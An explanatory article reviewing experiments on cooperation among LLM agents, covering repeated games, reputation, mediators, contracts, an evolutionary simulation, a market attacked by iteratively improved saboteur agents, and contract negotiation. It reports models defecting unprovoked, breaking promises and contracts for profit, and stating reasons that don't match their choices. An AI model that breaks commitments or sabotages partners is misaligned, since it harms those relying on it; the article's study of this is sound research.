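Repetition worked well for the language model agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, where most of the selfish learners that started from scratch did worse. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reports a bias towards cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But in the other two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected unprovoked in the first round.

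Reputation was the least effective option for promoting cooperation, and the longer record that the theorem relies on was less effective than the shorter one. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that long histories may be hard for the models to use.

The models also didn't respond to δ as the theory predicts. A higher δ makes a good reputation more valuable, but with the shorter record, the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 1.54 points at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9. Under repetition, changing δ made no clear difference. The models apparently cooperated because the game was repeated, without calculating how much future payoffs were worth.

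They may have learned this from their training data, which surely contains many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hiding the game's name does little to stop models from recognizing it. In a sample of reasoning that Tewolde and colleagues print, Gemini identifies "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs. But familiarity can't explain everything. As far as Tewolde and colleagues know, nobody had tested AI agents on this version of the trust game before, yet under repetition and both reputation systems, the models did better in it than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

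The averages also don't show how contracts divided the gains. Because contracts move points between agents, a model can score above 1 at the others' expense. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, even though agents could refuse bad contracts. That result varied widely, though, because Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times. They rely on totals over more than 50,000 decisions and don't claim that individual match-ups are statistically significant.

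### What happens when better models spread

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who switch to the models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplies each model's share by

e^(0.1 × payoff),

where the payoff is what the model earns on average against the current population, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

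Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because more cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out. With repetition, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators or contracts it rose to almost exactly 1. The simulation needs a payoff for each fixed match-up, so it was not run for reputation, where partners change every round.

This is good evidence that cooperation was beneficial among these six models. Repetition is notable because, unlike a mediator or a contract, it needs no enforcer.

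The simulation involves no learning. The models' behaviour stays fixed and only their shares of the population change, so a strategy that none of the six uses can never appear. Unlike the reinforcement learners described earlier, which had to discover reciprocity, these models already used it at the start. The simulation also starts from equal shares, so it doesn't show how large the basin of attraction is. A population that begins with very few cooperative models might end up defecting.

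The simulation is also a poor guide to which model is best. If one model consistently earns 0.1 points more than another, its share relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 steps. With only three runs per match-up, a 0.1-point gap can easily be due to chance.

### A market with saboteurs

A model built to exploit others might also do better than any of the six. Tewolde and colleagues leave this question open, but Ng and Shen (2026) tested something close to it in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. They set up a market with 18 copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3, each told to care only about its own total. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. It could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return.

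Ng and Shen compared eight conditions over 200 rounds while adding up to 16 simple saboteurs. The agents could message each other in every condition, and in all but one they also had a reputation score, contracts, a mediator, penalties or some other mechanism. Mediation held up best against the saboteurs.

They then attacked the mediated market with language model saboteurs, improving the saboteurs' instructions over six versions. The most successful version lowered the honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, but trade continued. This result, from a richer setting, supports CoopEval's favourable result for mediators. However, all the honest agents were the same model, and the improved saboteurs were tested only against this mechanism.

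### Proposing and voting

Someone has to design the mediator or contract, and in CoopEval the models did this themselves. Every model proposed one, and then each could vote for any number of proposals. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A mediator's plan had to specify one action for each possible number of delegating agents, and a contract had to set a payment for each action.

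Most proposals were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the other players did. Contracts for the trust game were harder to design, perhaps because the two players have different roles. Claude's contracts made cooperation stable there 83% of the time, and the other models' contracts did so 50–67% of the time.

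One good proposal was often enough, because the models could usually recognise it. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time, and all the agents then signed the winning contract even more often.

GPT-4o and Qwen often approved a mediator and then failed to delegate to it. Tewolde and colleagues think this explains why contracts did better than mediators in the mixed population but no better once the weaker models had died out. In Stag Hunt, which already has a good equilibrium, GPT-4o and Qwen did poorly with contracts but well with every other mechanism, possibly because an unnecessary contract confuses weaker models.

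### The reasons the models gave

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. The models often cited trust and influence over the other agent's later behaviour under repetition and reputation, but hardly ever with mediators or contracts. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other agents would do. The models almost never cited fairness between players.

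These explanations fit the idea that a selfish agent can cooperate because the new option makes it worthwhile. But the models were instructed to maximise their own points, so their explanations may partly repeat those instructions. Their stated reasons also don't always match their choices. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was better whatever the others did, but then randomised to "stay unpredictable".

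### Contracts that the models negotiate

In CoopEval, a contract is a short list of payments. Wyse and colleagues let pairs of models negotiate more detailed agreements in a board game called CT-Bench. A red and a blue player cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player has plenty of chips of its own colour but none of the other's. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't earns nothing.

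Both players can finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, only the red player can on 40, and neither can on the remaining 20. The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues added three kinds of contract, which the players negotiate before the first move:

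- **Programmatic:** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A language model turns the agreement into structured data, both players approve it, and a program then transfers the chips automatically.
- **Natural-language:** The players negotiate the same kind of agreement, but it stays in the form of their conversation. At every move, another language model rereads the conversation and judges whether the agreement covers that move.
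- **Points-sharing:** The players agree how much of the 20 points for finishing each will give to the other. A program transfers the points at the end.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself, with a prompt that described it as selfish. The table gives their averages over all the boards.

| | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 77% | 60% |
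| **Programmatic** | 89% | 79% |
| **Natural-language** | 75% | 57% |
| **Points-sharing** | 78% | 62% |

Programmatic contracts helped because they replaced promises that a partner could break. When players could swap chips on the spot, which requires little trust, the contracts raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%.

The clearest case is GPT-4.1 playing Qwen-3-30B on boards where neither could finish alone. When Qwen moved first, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3 points. With a programmatic contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5 points. Sharing points barely helped, because Qwen could still refuse to pay for GPT-4.1's moves.

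Natural-language contracts failed for a different reason. On the boards where neither player could finish alone, each needed two chips from the other. Under both kinds of chip contract, players agreed to cover only about 1.3 squares each, so they still had to make further deals. With natural-language contracts they made about half as many further deals, often arguing that the contract already covered what they needed. Both players finished in 46% of these games, compared with 61% without a contract. Adding the option therefore left these agents worse off, even though they could have ignored it.

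The judge was probably not the cause. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among 1,155 moves it approved, though this count excludes any moves it wrongly refused.

### Who gains from the contracts

On boards where only the red player could finish alone, programmatic contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the red player's. Only 6% of these games left both players better off than they could have been alone. The models often split the squares equally, even though the red player could have asked for more. Agents that were better at pursuing their own interests might have refused such contracts or demanded more.

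Sharing points led to harder bargaining. On the same boards, 39% of the points-sharing contracts gave points to only one player. The stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when GPT-4.1 could see how much its partner depended on it, and 5.1 points when it couldn't. Even on boards where the players had equal bargaining power, the player that spoke first got about 60% of the points that changed hands.

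Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board. They repeated the GPT-4.1 games five times and got the same ranking of contracts for that model.

### When nobody enforces the contract

A program or a judge carried out the mediators and contracts in all these experiments. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) removed this support. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, and either side can break it. They carry out the contract over several weeks, while prices change and some of the food spoils or gets lost.

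The models broke their contracts in 16–90% of games against partners that kept theirs. They still did so when the contract was easy to fulfil, because breaking it earned them more. The theory predicts this for selfish agents when a contract changes nobody's payoffs.

The models also struggled to write good contracts when conditions were uncertain. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. A simple negotiating rule did better. The models rarely added clauses about what to do if something went wrong unless the prompt suggested it.

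Prompts that told the models not to break contracts, or that described institutional incentives against doing so, reduced breaches to 2.8–13.1% but also considerably reduced what the models earned. An owner who only wants profit therefore has a reason to leave out an instruction to be honest, just as they have a reason to remove prosocial training. Real penalties for breaking a contract don't depend on the owner's goodwill, but someone must be able to detect the breach and collect the penalty.
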